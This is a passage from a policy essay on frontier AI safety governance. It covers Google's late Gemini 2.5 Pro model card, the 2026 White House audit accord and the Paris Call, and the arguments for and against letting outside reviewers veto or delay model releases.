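Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro the following March without a model card, its version of a system card. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reports that Google published a six-page card three weeks later and a longer report in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its promise. They complained that the card had no real detail about outside testing and that Google would not confirm whether the UK AI Security Institute had taken part.

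Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the institute and "other third-party testers" had tested Gemini 2.5. This may all be true. Google had called the March version a "preview" and promised a detailed report with the final version, and the Seoul commitments set no publication deadline that ruled out waiting until then.

Google's reply, five months after the release, still left the most important questions open. It named only one tester and gave no dates, so readers couldn't tell whether the institute had finished testing before the public got the model. They also couldn't ask the other testers, because Google hadn't named them.

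In their letter, the lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and to name every outside tester and the exact testing dates. Those rules would have let anyone check whether Google had kept its promise, but not whether it acted on the results, because the lawmakers didn't ask Google to publish its answers to the testers.

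A promise also needs to specify which models it covers. Nolan notes that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier.

### The accord and the Paris Call

Under the White House accord that six companies signed on September 29, 2026, findings would at least go to people with authority. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that, under the accord, an outside auditor should assess whether each company's safety controls work. An independent board committee should then receive the auditor's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

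Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding". But NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and doesn't settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies have since agreed to each hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, and to aim for the board committee to review compliance by January 31, 2027. These dates are useful because outsiders can easily see whether a company has missed them. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a committee that meets a month after the company hires its auditor may have little to review.

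The Paris Call of November 9 is much vaguer. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements" (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). A developer could keep this promise by carrying on as before. The signatories also promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation, but this adds little where no authority has set or recognised any.

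OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta did not. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, agrees with the Paris Call's aims. But he says in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* that it will fail without regulators to follow it up.

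### Whether reviewers should be able to delay a release

Under all these arrangements, the developer can still release a model after a bad review, unless a government stops it. Some people would prefer to give reviewers a veto.

One argument against a veto is that reviewers are experts on only part of the decision. A virologist can judge whether a model would help someone make a weapon, but has no special knowledge of how many patients might benefit from an earlier launch. The FRONTIER Act has this problem even without a veto, because its reviewers judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risks enough for the model's benefits to outweigh them, which is partly a question of values.

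Accountability is another concern. Nobody elected METR or SecureBio, and the public would find it hard to remove a reviewer who blocked useful products without good reason. A developer could also blame a reviewer who approved a model that later caused harm.

A veto would also put reviewers under more pressure, because each decision could be worth billions of dollars to the developer. When Thiokol's engineers advised against launching Challenger, some NASA managers objected strongly, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. The investigating commission concluded that they did this to accommodate NASA, a major customer. If a veto made reviewers more lenient, the public would lose both their honest warnings and the protection the veto was meant to provide.

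The developer has a stake in the launch and finds advice easiest to ignore when a competitor is about to release something better. OpenAI kept developing adult mode after all eight members of its well-being council warned against it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators and that the law should require outside evaluations.

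Advice can work well when the recipient has to answer it. The National Transportation Safety Board can't order changes, but the US transport secretary must reply to each of its recommendations within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The board has long reported that recipients adopt about 80% of its recommendations. AI reviewers will probably have less success, because the board usually issues recommendations after a crash that everyone knows about, while an AI reviewer may be warning about something that has never happened.

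A power to delay a launch briefly is easier to justify than a permanent veto. Suppose five in every 100 new models are too dangerous to release, and a reviewer objects to 70% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. On average, the reviewer would object to 3.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, so almost three-quarters of the objections would be mistaken, which is far too many for a permanent veto. But if each objection delayed the launch by two weeks, and the developer used the time to fix any real danger, the delays would be worthwhile if a dangerous release did at least about 2.7 times as much harm as a mistaken delay.

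Under the FRONTIER Act, a reviewer who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary would decide whether to suspend the model. A provisional suspension order would expire after 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless renewed. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. A reviewer could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, but not if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

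Letting the commerce secretary stop a launch is better than a private veto, because the secretary answers to the public and has to give reasons. But this power covers only imminent catastrophes. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that helped develop the idea of licensed reviewers and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier. Political pressure could also make the secretary hesitate to act on a warning.

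The US government currently has no general system for approving models. Trump's June 2026 executive order asks developers to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release, but Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause that bars using the testing scheme to create a licensing requirement. That month, the White House still told OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. An informal request like this can delay a launch as effectively as an order, but it comes without the published reasons or the right to a hearing that would let outsiders judge whether the delay was justified.

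A developer could adopt a modest version of the bill's approach by contract. If the reviewer objected in writing to a specific safety claim, the developer would wait 14 days before launching. During that time, the independent board committee would hear from the reviewer directly, without the company's managers present. It would then decide whether the launch should go ahead and would publish its reasons. The committee might still side with the company, but its members couldn't later claim they were unaware of the objection.
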